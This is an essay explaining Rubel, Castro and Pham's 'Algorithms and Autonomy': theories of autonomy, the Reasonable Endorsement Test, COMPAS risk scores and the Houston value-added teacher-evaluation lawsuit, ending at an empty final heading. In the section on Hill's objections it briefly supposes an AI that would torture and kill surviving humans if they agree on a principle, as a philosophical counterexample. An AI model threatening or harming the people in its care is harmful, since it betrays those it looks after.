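# Alan Rubel on autonomy, agency and reasonable endorsement in algorithmic decisions

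## What Rubel and his co-authors mean by autonomy

Alan Rubel is a professor in the Information School of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he works on privacy, surveillance and algorithmic decision-making. He earned a law degree there in 2003 and a doctorate in philosophy in 2006, according to UW–Madison's *Alan Rubel* page. He joined the faculty in 2010 and became the school's director in 2021, according to UW–Madison Information School's *New director for the iSchool* (2021), and stepped down in 2025. He has kept working with the ideas described here, and UW–Madison Information School's *Information School research roundup* (2025) lists an article he co-wrote arguing that US immigration enforcement violates principles of autonomy and agency when it relies on commercial databases.

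Rubel states those ideas most fully in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), which he wrote with the philosophers Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. Castro has since joined Rubel's school, according to UW–Madison's *Clinton Castro* page; Pham was at the California Institute of Technology when the book came out. In the book's *Acknowledgments*, the three trace the beginnings of its third, fourth and seventh chapters to their earlier article, *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (2020).

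Rubel and his co-authors write about automated decision systems. Such a system consists of a set of rules or a statistical model, together with the institution that uses it, and it makes or shapes decisions about people. They include the institution because they think much of the moral trouble comes from human psychology and social structures, and less from the software. They often discuss the value-added model, a statistical model that estimates a teacher's contribution to students' test-score growth.

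The book starts by asking how algorithmic decisions can wrong people. A school district that dismisses a teacher harms her, but districts sometimes have good reason to dismiss people, so the harm alone does not show that the district wronged her. The claim that Houston wronged the teachers it dismissed over their value-added scores therefore needs further argument. Bias may explain the wrong in some cases, but Rubel, Castro and Pham, in the book's *Introduction* (2021), describe a case that it does not seem to fit. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, although its maker warns against using it to set sentences. Given his record and the facts of the case, Loomis would plausibly have received the same sentence without the scores.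 He is also White, and COMPAS appears to disadvantage Black defendants. So if the court wronged him, neither a longer sentence nor racial discrimination explains how.

In a footnote to the 2020 article, Rubel and his colleagues allow that the wrongs they have in mind are harms if "harm" includes damage to a person's moral interests as a human being. This concedes little, because they still have to specify which moral interest is at stake, which they identify as autonomy.

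### Self-government and its varieties

Autonomy is fundamentally self-government. People develop their own sense of what matters, make decisions based on it and act on those decisions, with more or less success. In the book's second chapter, *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham use workplace examples to show that autonomy requires more than doing what one wants. An employee works unpaid hours because her employer threatens to fire her. Another does so because her employer lies that the company will otherwise fail. A third, afraid of losing her job, talks herself into embracing the extra work to make it feel manageable. A fourth, repeatedly passed over for promotion by the boss, decides that the management jobs were never attractive anyway. All four do what they prefer, in a sense, but the first is coerced, the second is deceived, and the last two have adaptive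 preferences, meaning preferences that have narrowed to fit the options available.

Autonomy also varies in scope. In the chapter's example, Ali runs most of her life as she pleases, but her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for other work. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at her job. Bari is poor and isolated, and her family expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband, though she has plenty of latitude in how she does these things. She has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. So a particular act of manipulation can wrong someone even if she has global autonomy. And although nobody is coercing Bari today, that does not show that anyone respects her autonomy.

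Rubel and his co-authors also adopt four senses of autonomy from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: a capacity, a condition, an ideal and a right. In their example, a hostage has the capacity because she can weigh facts and reasons and decide in line with them, so she could govern herself if her captors let her go. An infant has only the potential to develop this capacity. The hostage lacks the condition of autonomy, which means actually examining one's values and steering one's life by them. Her captors also violate her right to autonomy, which is the claim that others recognise her as able to govern herself and leave her decisions to her. The ideal is more demanding because it requires self-government to fit with membership of a family and a community. A father who reflects at length and then abandons his small children for a life he truly prefers may be governing himself successfully, but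 he falls short of the ideal.

### Christman and Oshana

This leaves open what makes a life or a choice a person's own. Philosophers disagree about the answer, and the book takes one representative from each side.

In his account of psychological autonomy, John Christman takes self-government to be the right relation between a person and their own motives and values. He sets two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The first is competence, which means that the person has basic values, can reflect on them critically and can form effective intentions to act on them. The second, authenticity, is hypothetical. If the person reflected on those values in a sustained way, they would not feel alienated from them, meaning they would be able to fit the values into an acceptable story of who they have been over time. This reflection must take place in a range of circumstances, cover how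 the person came by the values, and be free of distortion.

Those additions answer a difficulty in earlier theories, which asked whether a person endorses their desires at a higher level, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. Oppression or manipulation can distort the endorsement as easily as the desire. The endorsement would then need a further endorsement, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out this regress. Christman's view takes a person's history into account but remains procedural, because no particular value, even a submissive one, disqualifies a person from autonomy. Philosophers call what he describes procedural independence.

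Marina Oshana thinks this leaves out most of what matters, because people are more than their psychologies. She defines personal autonomy as a person's actual power to direct their own life in their social circumstances. She keeps conditions similar to Christman's competence conditions (self-awareness, rationality, self-respect) and adds substantive independence, meaning social conditions that let a person live by their own values. The person needs a baseline of security, enough money that nobody controls them financially, and freedom to hold values that powerful people dislike without suffering for it. Serious misinformation or a lack of decent options can take this independence away. For example, someone who can only choose between bland food now and bland food later does not have autonomy over their diet. Oshana considers these conditions part of autonomy itself, not just aids to it.

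Rubel and colleagues illustrate the point with New York City's stop-and-frisk programme. Between 2004 and 2012 the police made more than 4.4 million street stops. Just over half of the people stopped were Black, in a city that was 23 percent Black, and 98.5 percent of the frisks found no weapon. A single stop takes little time and restricts most people's freedom only slightly. But the stops were so frequent, and so loosely connected with crime, that many residents' ability to go about their day depended on the whim of the police. That exposure to arbitrary power reduced their substantive independence even on days when no officer approached them.

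Two of Oshana's examples illustrate the disagreement. The first is the "angel of the house", a figure that goes back to a poem by Coventry Patmore and Virginia Woolf's critique of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. This woman chooses a subservient marriage in which she has no say in important financial and family decisions and acquires none of the skills or connections that would let her leave. Yet she has reflected on her values, finds the life wholly gratifying, and was not led to it by conditions that taught her she was inferior, so she passes Christman's tests. Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because other people run her life, and thinks it makes no difference that she arranged this herself.

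The "would-be surrendered woman" is the reverse case. She is educated, well off and professionally successful, and she controls the course of her life. But fundamentally she wants to defer to a controlling partner, so her life is alien to her deepest values. Oshana counts her as autonomous and Christman does not.

### How far the two accounts agree

Rubel, Castro and Pham call their view of autonomy ecumenical because it does not choose between the two kinds of theory. They want to explain what is wrong with certain automated decision systems, and for that they need only the complaints that both kinds support.

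Their best case is a woman raised under oppression who embraces the subservience her community demands. Oshana and Christman both find that she is wronged and lacks autonomy, but they explain this differently. Oshana says her circumstances deny her substantive independence. Christman says she would, in all likelihood, feel alienated from her values if she considered how she had acquired them. If someone with such an upbringing did reflect at length and felt no alienation, Christman would have to call this person autonomous, and Oshana would disagree if their surroundings still constrained them. Even so, Rubel and his co-authors argue that both philosophers can condemn the upbringing, Christman because such conditions tend to produce alienation and Oshana because the limitation is wrong in itself. The two also disagree about whether the would-be surrendered woman is autonomous, but nobody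 has wronged her as Oshana describes her, so no moral complaint depends on the answer.

The combined view gives authenticity a smaller role, as evidence of autonomy rather than a necessary or sufficient condition for it. If people would feel alienated from their own values on reflection, that suggests something in their circumstances has compromised their self-government, though further facts can override this evidence. In the would-be surrendered woman's case, her money, education and freedom to change course would presumably override it. Rubel and his co-authors add that fostering authenticity matters morally in its own right, because people are the source of what is valuable in their lives.

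Their account is less neutral than "ecumenical" suggests. Rubel and his co-authors reject Christman's view that authenticity is necessary for autonomy, and they follow Oshana closely in saying that autonomy requires substantive independence. But in the *Introduction* they write that "fully realized autonomy" demands both procedural and substantive independence, and they list authenticity under the procedural part. This is consistent with their rejection of Christman's view only if full autonomy requires more than autonomy as such.

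The angel of the house is a harder test than any of the cases they use to reconcile the two accounts, and they do not return to her when they reconcile them. The accounts overlapped in the other cases because of an oppressive upbringing, which gave Christman something to object to. Oshana rules this out by stipulation. Christman could reply, as he has about similar cases, that a richer description would reveal some hidden alienation, but that changes the example. He could also say that marriages like hers tend to alienate people, but that would be a complaint about such marriages in general, and Oshana's objection is about this woman. So in this case the two theories seem to disagree about whether anything is wrong, and not only about how to explain it.

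Shared intuitions don't settle the disagreement either, because feminist philosophers disagree about whether a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission is autonomous, as Khader (2020) points out. Christman is among those who allow that a traditional life can be autonomous. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends a version of that position, on which a person can autonomously choose deference, even submission, if she does so competently and authorises it at the start or as it continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the worry that requiring substantive independence reserves the word "autonomous" for lives that a particular political outlook approves of. Defenders of the requirement answer that a purely procedural notion cannot capture why people value autonomy, and that reasonable people could share the values built into a weakly substantive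 one.

This probably doesn't matter much for the book, because the angel chose her situation, whereas school districts and courts impose scores on people who did not ask for them. The closest to a hard case would be a teacher who, after years under a value-added model, had come to see her score as the true measure of her work. She resembles the person raised under oppression more than she resembles the angel, so both theories could object to the practice. But if she felt no alienation on reflection, Christman's objection would mainly be to what such practices tend to do to teachers, rather than to what this one did to her.

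### The charge of individualism, and an assumption

Feminist critics have long objected that theories of autonomy assume an unrealistic person who is isolated, hyperrational, disembodied and free of responsibilities to others. Rubel and colleagues mostly agree. They call the critiques "so clearly correct" that any plausible account today has to be explicitly relational. Their reply draws on Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who separate several things the charge of "atomism" might mean. One is that autonomous people would have to create their values from nothing, and another is that they would have to be who they are independently of their relationships. No human being meets either condition, but autonomy requires neither. It is enough that people can form values competently and authentically and have some claim against arbitrary interference. A third possible meaning is only that theories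 of autonomy treat people as distinct from one another, and people obviously are distinct.

A related criticism is that these theories have ignored care, and with it the work that societies have assigned to women. The reply is to count the ability to enter and sustain caring relationships among the competences that autonomy involves. Substantive independence is also compatible with needing other people. Business partners may need each other's expertise and still be independent in the relevant sense, provided neither can make arbitrary demands on the other. The reply works because it abandons the view of autonomy that the critics attacked. It also suits Oshana's account better than Christman's, since she includes social relations in her definition of autonomy, while he treats them as causes of what people come to value.

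Rubel, Castro and Pham offer no comparable reply to people who think autonomy is the wrong place to start. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, or a virtue ethicist, who judges them by the character they express, might reach the same verdict on Loomis or the Houston teachers for different reasons. Rubel and his co-authors do not claim that autonomy is the only value that bears on automated decision systems. They call it a "rock-bottom assumption" of the project that autonomy is morally valuable and important enough to support their arguments, and they say that a reader who rejects this assumption will probably not be persuaded.

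## The Reasonable Endorsement Test

Someone can agree that autonomy is valuable and still not know what it forbids a school district or a court to do. In the book's third chapter, *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham try to solve this problem by deriving a single test from several theories of what respect for autonomy requires. They then use the test to judge particular systems.

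### From valuing autonomy to respecting it

Rubel and his coauthors begin with an argument from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A person who decides what matters to her and acts on it treats her ability to do this as a source of value. It can't be valuable just because it is hers, since that would be egoism, so the value must lie in the ability itself. Other people have the same ability, so she must count theirs as a source of value too.

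An egoist could resist the last step by saying that each person has reason to value their own self-government but not anyone else's. The chapter doesn't answer this objection, but its conclusion doesn't depend entirely on Korsgaard. A utilitarian such as John Stuart Mill could also reach it by appealing to well-being. People are generally good at working out how to pursue what they care about, and being able to do so is part of living well, so anyone with reason to promote well-being has reason to respect autonomy.

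Kant's Humanity Formula gives a first idea of what this respect involves. It requires people always to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, as long as the passenger doesn't treat the driver as only that. Derek Parfit took the core of the formula to be his Consent Principle, which rules out treating people in ways they could not rationally consent to. Deception is a clear violation because it bypasses a person's own reasons.

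If consent were the only test, everyone would have a veto, including people who want far more than their share. John Rawls's political philosophy offers a way to limit that veto. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They must be rational, meaning they have aims and can work out how to achieve them, and reasonable, meaning they will keep to fair terms of cooperation if others do.

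T. M. Scanlon applies a similar idea to how individuals treat one another, holding that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, illustrates this with behaviour that mildly amuses the people who do it and does trivial harm each time, but seriously harms anyone who suffers it repeatedly. The victims can reasonably reject a principle that permits the behaviour, but nobody can reasonably reject one that forbids it, because a ban only deprives people of a little amusement. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many people's small amusements can't be added together to outweigh one person's serious harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* treats this refusal to add up burdens across people as one of the main differences between Scanlon and the utilitarians.

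Rubel, Castro and Pham think these theories overlap enough to support one requirement, which they call the Reasonable Endorsement Test. An act is permissible only when it is "allowed by principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse". In the cases that interest them, the act is subjecting someone to an automated decision system.

### Endorsing a principle and being unable to reject it

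People can reasonably endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it sets fair terms of social cooperation. Most teachers care about educating children, so they can accept an assessment of their teaching as an expression of their own values. A teacher who has stopped caring can still accept it, because any fair arrangement would include some way of finding out who teaches badly. Considering fair terms also brings in the interests of pupils, who are affected by the assessment even though they are not the ones being scored.

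Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject instead of what they accept because, as Suikkanen explains, some people care so little about their own interests that they will put up with bad treatment. If morality depended on what people accept, it would be all right to mistreat them. But they could reasonably reject the mistreatment, even if they never would.

"Could reasonably endorse" may not protect such people as well. Suppose a teacher is willing to lose her career to a crude scoring scheme because she believes it will help her pupils slightly. The scheme fits her values, so it seems she could endorse it. She could also reasonably reject it, because she would lose her career for small gains to others. The scheme therefore fails under Scanlon's formula but apparently passes the Reasonable Endorsement Test. Her less generous colleagues may give her some protection, since the principle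 must be one that they could endorse too, but not if all the teachers are like her.

The test states only a necessary condition, so passing it would not make the scheme permissible. But if the scheme passed, Rubel, Castro and Pham would have no explanation of what is wrong with it. They say their wording has a similar effect to Scanlon's, because reasonable people compare their burdens with other people's. That is true only if comparing burdens can make it unreasonable to endorse a heavy sacrifice that fits one's own values. This is probably the better reading, though it leaves little difference between their test and Scanlon's.

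### The four factors

Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that whether people could reasonably endorse a system depends on four factors: reliability, responsibility, stakes and relative burden. They develop these factors by examining IMPACT, a teacher-evaluation scheme in Washington, DC. The first three were already in the 2020 article by Rubel and colleagues, and the book adds the fourth.

Reliability means being consistently accurate, though not necessarily infallible. Teachers can accept having their teaching assessed, but this gives them no reason to accept a measure that often rates good teaching as bad.

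An accurate system can still hold people accountable for things they aren't responsible for. Two teachers might score badly on a system that correctly measures how much pupils learn, one because she set work that didn't suit the curriculum and the other because her classroom has no air-conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score, so teachers could not reasonably endorse the system. The responsibility factor also covers things that people can control but shouldn't have to answer for. A teacher could perhaps raise scores by bringing snacks to every class or repairing the air-conditioner herself, but a school can't reasonably demand this of her. The authors give no general account of what counts as a reasonable demand, because they think it varies too much from one setting to another.

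Responsibility is a matter of degree. In one footnote, Rubel and his coauthors accept that teachers could endorse a system in which jobs disappear when the local population falls, even though the fall is nobody's fault. In another footnote, about sentencing, they say that a system becomes harder to accept as it uses more factors for which people are not responsible.

Stakes are perhaps the most important factor. If a school sends teachers their scores privately as feedback and never uses them for promotion or dismissal, teachers might accept the scores even if they are inaccurate or partly reflect things outside their control. Once bonuses and jobs depend on the scores, teachers can reasonably insist that they be accurate and reflect only what teachers are responsible for.

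Relative burden is the share of a system's burdens that falls on one group compared with others. Every system distributes burdens and benefits in some way; a music recommender, for example, favours some artists over others. An unequal burden counts against a system if it is arbitrary, as when a test gives English teachers lower scores for no reason connected with their work. It also counts if it reflects a distinction that is morally unjustifiable for some other reason, as in the book's example of a test that gives male kindergarten teachers lower scores because small children respond less well to men. Finally, a burden may compound one that a group already bears, as often happens with race or poverty.

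Satisfying these criteria is necessary for permissibility but not sufficient. A system could do well on all four and still be wrong because, for example, nobody can find out how it works. The authors also say the list is incomplete. "Necessary" must mean that a system has to do well enough on the four factors taken together, not on each separately, since the private feedback scores may be unreliable and still acceptable.

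Rubel, Castro and Pham say little about how to apply the four factors, which concern systems, to a test that concerns principles. Presumably anyone who uses a system relies on some principle that allows systems of that kind. A district that dismisses teachers over inaccurate scores needs something like "employers may dismiss people on the basis of poor measurements", which teachers have good reason not to endorse. But the district might describe its principle as "employers may use the best measure they have", which many teachers could endorse. Whether the system passes the test depends on which description is right, and the four factors don't settle this. They are better understood as reasons that people would have for or against a principle.

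### Loomis and the COMPAS score

The case of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant whose judge referred to his COMPAS scores, shows how the factors apply outside schools. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting. Rubel and colleagues recount that under his plea agreement, the state dropped the three most serious charges, but the judge could still treat the facts behind them as true. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

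COMPAS does moderately well on reliability. Researchers associated with Northpointe, the company that developed it, found it accurate in about 68 percent of cases. It does worse on responsibility, because its questionnaire includes questions about how old the defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent or sibling has ever been in jail. The stakes were a prison sentence. Rubel, Castro and Pham think a defendant could more plausibly endorse COMPAS in its intended role, which includes matching offenders with drug treatment or housing.

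It is less clear how high the stakes of the score itself were. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it, and found that he had given the score "little or no weight". So Loomis faced a severe punishment to which the score may have contributed almost nothing, and Rubel and colleagues' account of stakes does not separate the severity of the punishment from the score's contribution to it. They report that the court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required presentence reports that use the tool to include a warning about its limitations.

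As for relative burden, Loomis complained that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that this made the tool more accurate, and the authors agree, since ignoring sex could exaggerate women's risk. Their own concern is race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe answered that, within each risk category, Black and White defendants reoffended at the same rate. Both claims can be true because they rely on different standards. Northpointe relied on calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, while ProPublica relied on classification parity, which requires errors to be equally common in each group.

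The book explains the conflict with an invented tool called SIMPLE COMPAS. Regardless of race, 80 percent of the people it rates high risk reoffend, compared with 20 percent of those it rates low risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 300 | 150 |
| High risk, reoffend | 160 | 40 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 80 | 80 |

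The tool is calibrated, but it wrongly rates 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13.3 percent) and 10 of the 150 White defendants (6.7 percent) as high risk. The gap is wider among defendants who don't reoffend, who have the most reason to complain. The tool rates 40 of the 120 Black defendants in this group as high risk (33.3 percent), compared with 10 of the 90 White defendants (11.1 percent). The book does not give these last two rates, but they follow from its numbers.

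The cause is that the groups reoffend at different rates, 60 percent for Black defendants and 40 percent for White defendants. A tool calibrated so that 80 percent of high-risk defendants and 20 percent of low-risk defendants reoffend must rate (*b* − 0.2)/0.6 of a group high risk, where *b* is the share of the group that reoffends. That is two-thirds of the Black defendants and one-third of the White defendants. The larger high-risk group also contains more people who would not have reoffended.

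The tool is wrong about exactly 20 percent of each group, but most of its mistakes about Black defendants count against them, while most of its mistakes about White defendants count in their favour. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, which supports the authors' view that the distribution of burdens needs separate attention.

### Is an equal burden better?

To show that relative burden is a separate factor, Rubel, Castro and Pham add some background. Black and White people use illegal drugs at similar rates, but the police stop and search Black people more, so more of them face charges. The penalties are sensible. They argue that SIMPLE COMPAS then raises no problem of reliability, because it predicts arrests well, or of responsibility, because most of the people it rates high risk do break the law again.

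Both claims are open to doubt. If the police search Black people more often, arrest records are a poor guide to who offends, so the tool is less reliable than it looks. Black defendants are also not responsible for the extra attention that leads to their arrests, even if they are responsible for their offences. So the example may not isolate relative burden as cleanly as the authors want.

They then compare SIMPLE COMPAS with EVEN COMPAS, which operates where the police don't discriminate. EVEN COMPAS wrongly rates defendants as high risk at the same rate for everyone, and that rate equals SIMPLE COMPAS's rate for Black defendants. They say this is worse for White defendants and no better for Black defendants, yet they find SIMPLE COMPAS objectionable and perhaps not EVEN COMPAS. That looks like a preference for making some people worse off and no one better off, which philosophers call levelling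 down.

Contractualists can reply with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a lawn will survive if no more than a tenth of the population walks on it. People could reasonably reject a rule that lets only one racial group walk on the lawn, even if the alternative is that nobody does, because the rule is disrespectful to everyone else. A Black defendant could object to SIMPLE COMPAS on similar grounds. But unlike the lawn rule, SIMPLE COMPAS does not use race directly, so the disrespect seems to come mainly from the police, and the tool passes on the effects of their behaviour.

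The comparison also changes both the police's behavior and the distribution of errors. Suppose instead that the police kept discriminating and an official evened out the figures by rating more harmless White defendants high risk. Few people would think this an improvement. So EVEN COMPAS probably seems acceptable more because there is no discrimination than because the burden is equal. The authors don't recommend replacing one tool with the other, and someone who accepts their view can prefer a reform that lowers the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk. But the authors need a better example to show that an unequal burden is objectionable in itself.

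### Why fairness is not a fifth factor

Rubel, Castro and Pham don't simply call COMPAS unfair, because they think fairness is usually the conclusion of an argument. On their view, a system is fair if everyone could reasonably endorse it, so using fairness to decide what people could endorse would be circular.

They also distinguish formal fairness, the impartial application of rules, from substantive fairness, which depends on whether the rules respond to the moral reasons that matter. A deli that serves customers strictly in ticket order can still be unfair to someone who is unable to stand in line. Statistical definitions of fairness have the same limitation. Drawing on work by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, the authors argue that each standard definition can lead to harm. A rule against using protected characteristics can exaggerate women's risk. Classification parity may require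 a court to misclassify people deliberately when risk differs between groups. A lender can satisfy calibration and still discriminate, for instance by judging applicants on neighbourhood while ignoring income.

This is a good reason not to treat any one formula as the meaning of fairness. The authors themselves will find it harder to avoid the charge of circularity. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon faces a similar danger and therefore doesn't let people object to a principle on the ground that it would allow others to wrong them. This restriction permits objections to arbitrary and compounding burdens, since one can describe those burdens without first deciding what is wrong. It rules out objections to "morally unjustifiable" distinctions, because one can't know that marking down male kindergarten teachers is unjustifiable without already having a view about what schools owe them.

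### Hill's objections

Scott Hill, a philosopher who agrees with the book's verdicts, argued in 2024 that those verdicts can be justified without the test. He also thinks the test is false, and offers a counterexample. After a nuclear war, an AI looks after the few surviving humans. It treats them well, but it will torture and kill them all if they agree on a moral principle. It is surely permissible for one survivor to hug another. Yet if all the survivors endorsed a principle that permits hugging, they would all die, so Hill concludes that they could not reasonably endorse such a principle.

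The authors could reply that the test requires only that *each* person could endorse the principle, and each survivor could safely do so as long as someone else did not. But they also speak of principles that "everyone" could endorse, and a principle that people can't share is an odd basis for social cooperation. They might say instead that the AI's threat gives the survivors a reason to avoid agreeing, but no reason to think hugging unfair. This reply is more promising, but the authors would have to count only the effects of acting on a principle, whereas Scanlon considers what would happen if people generally adopted it. They could make this change without altering anything they say about teachers or defendants. Hill himself also allows that a theory with counterexamples can be useful where it works, as general relativity is for large objects.

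Hill's other objection matters more for the book. He argues that the four factors alone explain the test's verdicts, and that they fit rival moral theories equally well. A consequentialist can say that unreliable, high-stakes decisions have bad results, and a virtue ethicist can say that a virtuous person would not make them. Hill instead proposes a Convergence Test, under which using an algorithm is impermissible if every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is.

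The theories agree less than this suggests. Loomis would probably have received the same sentence without his score, so a consequentialist can't cite a bad result in his case and must object to the general practice. A consequentialist who simply adds up harms would also prefer SIMPLE COMPAS to EVEN COMPAS. Hill discusses Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner, who taught physical education and art in Tennessee. Their evaluations fell from the highest possible score to a middling one because the state's system used school-wide results in subjects they did not teach. Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner lost her eligibility for tenure. Rubel and colleagues object that the system merged each teacher's work with the whole school's performance. A consequentialist could have accepted this if the system had raised results enough, but the two teachers would still have had their complaint.

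Hill could adopt a more elaborate consequentialism that counts such treatment as a bad result in itself. Suikkanen describes a school of philosophers who try to build a version of consequentialism to match every plausible view of right and wrong, and argues that contractualism is just as flexible. But if one can adjust either theory to fit any verdict, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right. The Convergence Test also cannot settle cases in which plausible theories disagree, which is where a test would be most useful.

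Hill is right that a reader can accept the four factors without accepting Rubel, Castro and Pham's view of autonomy. Autonomy serves the narrower purpose of explaining why a person can have a complaint when the overall results are good or when the decision would have been the same anyway. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not appear to have replied to Hill in print. Their book partly answers him, because they expect other principles of social agreement to lead to the same verdicts in these cases, and challenge critics to show that a rival principle explains them better. Hill argues only that other theories can explain them equally well.

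## Houston's EVAAS teacher scores and the court case

Houston's teacher scores are a good check on the four factors because teachers sued the school district in federal court, and the judge described in detail how the district used the scores. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District appraised teachers on instructional practice, professional expectations and student performance. Wherever possible, it measured student performance with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a proprietary value-added model made by the software company SAS. Some subjects and grades had too little test data for a score.

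### From test results to a rating

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines the calculation in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). EVAAS compares the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The difference is an estimate, and its standard error indicates how much it would tend to vary by chance. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the Teacher Gain Index, which determines the teacher's rating.

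| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to less than 2 | Above |
| −1 to less than 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to less than −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose Ana's and Ben's students both grow by 3.0 points less than the state average. Ana's standard error is 1.49, so her index is −3.0/1.49, or −2.01, and she is rated "well below". Ben's standard error is 1.51, so his index is −1.99 and he is rated "below". Jesse Rothstein, an economist and expert for the teachers, told the court that there is no meaningful difference between two such scores.

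The index is also a weaker guide to the size of a shortfall than the labels suggest. If Cara's students fall 6 points short and her standard error is 4, her index is −1.5. She gets a milder rating than Ana, although her estimated shortfall is twice as large, because the evidence against her is weaker. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid acting on flukes, but some flukes will still affect ratings. Even if the model and its standard errors are correct, chance alone will put about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers below −2 each year.

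### What the district did with the ratings

Student performance made up 50 percent of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 through 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district also made low value-added growth a reason for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The school board's monitoring system set the cutoff for "ineffective" at −2.00, and the district evaluated principals partly on whether it met the goal. Meeting the goal required at least 85 percent of ineffective teachers to leave, but the court reports that 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 percent left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

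The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone over the score alone. The union's president named twelve members whose contracts he said the district had ended because of low scores. All twelve had resigned, retired or moved to another post without termination proceedings. The district had also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove for poor performance and a lack of student progress.

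Rubel and colleagues write that the court determined the scores were the sole basis for these departures, though the judge did not find that scores alone explained all of them. He did say that the record contradicted the district's denial, but he was deciding whether the threat to teachers' jobs was realistic enough for the case to continue.

### The May 2017 opinion

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several teachers sued the district in 2014, asking for an injunction against using the scores to end contracts but not for damages. Unions filed more than a dozen suits over teacher evaluation at about that time, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). The district asked for summary judgment, which would have let it win without a trial. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith, who had to view the evidence in the light most favourable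 to the plaintiffs, refused the request on one claim and granted it on the other three.

The claim that survived concerned procedural due process, the US constitutional right to notice and a meaningful hearing before the state takes away life, liberty or property. A public school teacher's contract counts as property. Under binding precedent, a district must give a teacher its reasons for dismissal in enough detail for her to show any errors in them.

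Houston's teachers could not do this. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that teachers who tried to replicate their own scores would fail. Rothstein also failed, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district said in a list of frequently asked questions that it would not recalculate one teacher's score because it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district, and the new analysis might change everyone else's results. The judge called this a "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on the others, a teacher can't verify hers without the data behind all of them.

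The judge relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them tested independently, and the appeals court held that this denied them due process. Houston argued that its teachers had received plenty of information, including general descriptions of the method and lists of the students linked to them. But the controllers had also learned about the laboratory's general methods, and could even cross-examine its director. The judge thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while academics still disputed whether value-added models measure teachers' effectiveness.

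The district also argued that due process could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the remedy was to drop the policy and keep the secrets protected. He also rejected the claim that the score was just one factor that a hearing officer might ignore, because the district had made it a ground for nonrenewal and used it to define ineffective teaching.

The other claims failed for different reasons:

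- **Rational basis.** The teachers argued that the scores were volatile, biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, and at odds with other measures of teaching. The judge ruled for the district even on the assumption that these criticisms were correct, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools that may achieve little.
- **Vagueness.** Teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the system worked. A rule can be unfair or prone to error without being unconstitutionally vague.
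- **Equal protection.** The teachers alleged that supervisors had to bring classroom-observation ratings into line with EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found a genuine dispute about the facts. But he didn't see how the practice would sort teachers into classes, and thought that any such classification would pass the rational-basis test anyway.

The alignment allegation matters more morally than it did legally. If it was true, classroom observation was not an independent check on the score, and the score counted for more than its official 50 or 30 percent.

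The judge decided only that the district could not win the teachers' procedural rights claim without a trial. He made no final finding of a violation, and the parties settled before any trial. Rubel and colleagues say the court determined that the district had infringed those rights, which is an understandable reading because the judge wrote that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

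According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed in the October 2017 settlement not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to make recommendations on appraisal, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses. The settlement did not rule out dismissals based on value-added scores that teachers could check, but the union expected it to end such dismissals too, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Loewus reports that the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it by the time of the settlement.

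### The four factors in Houston

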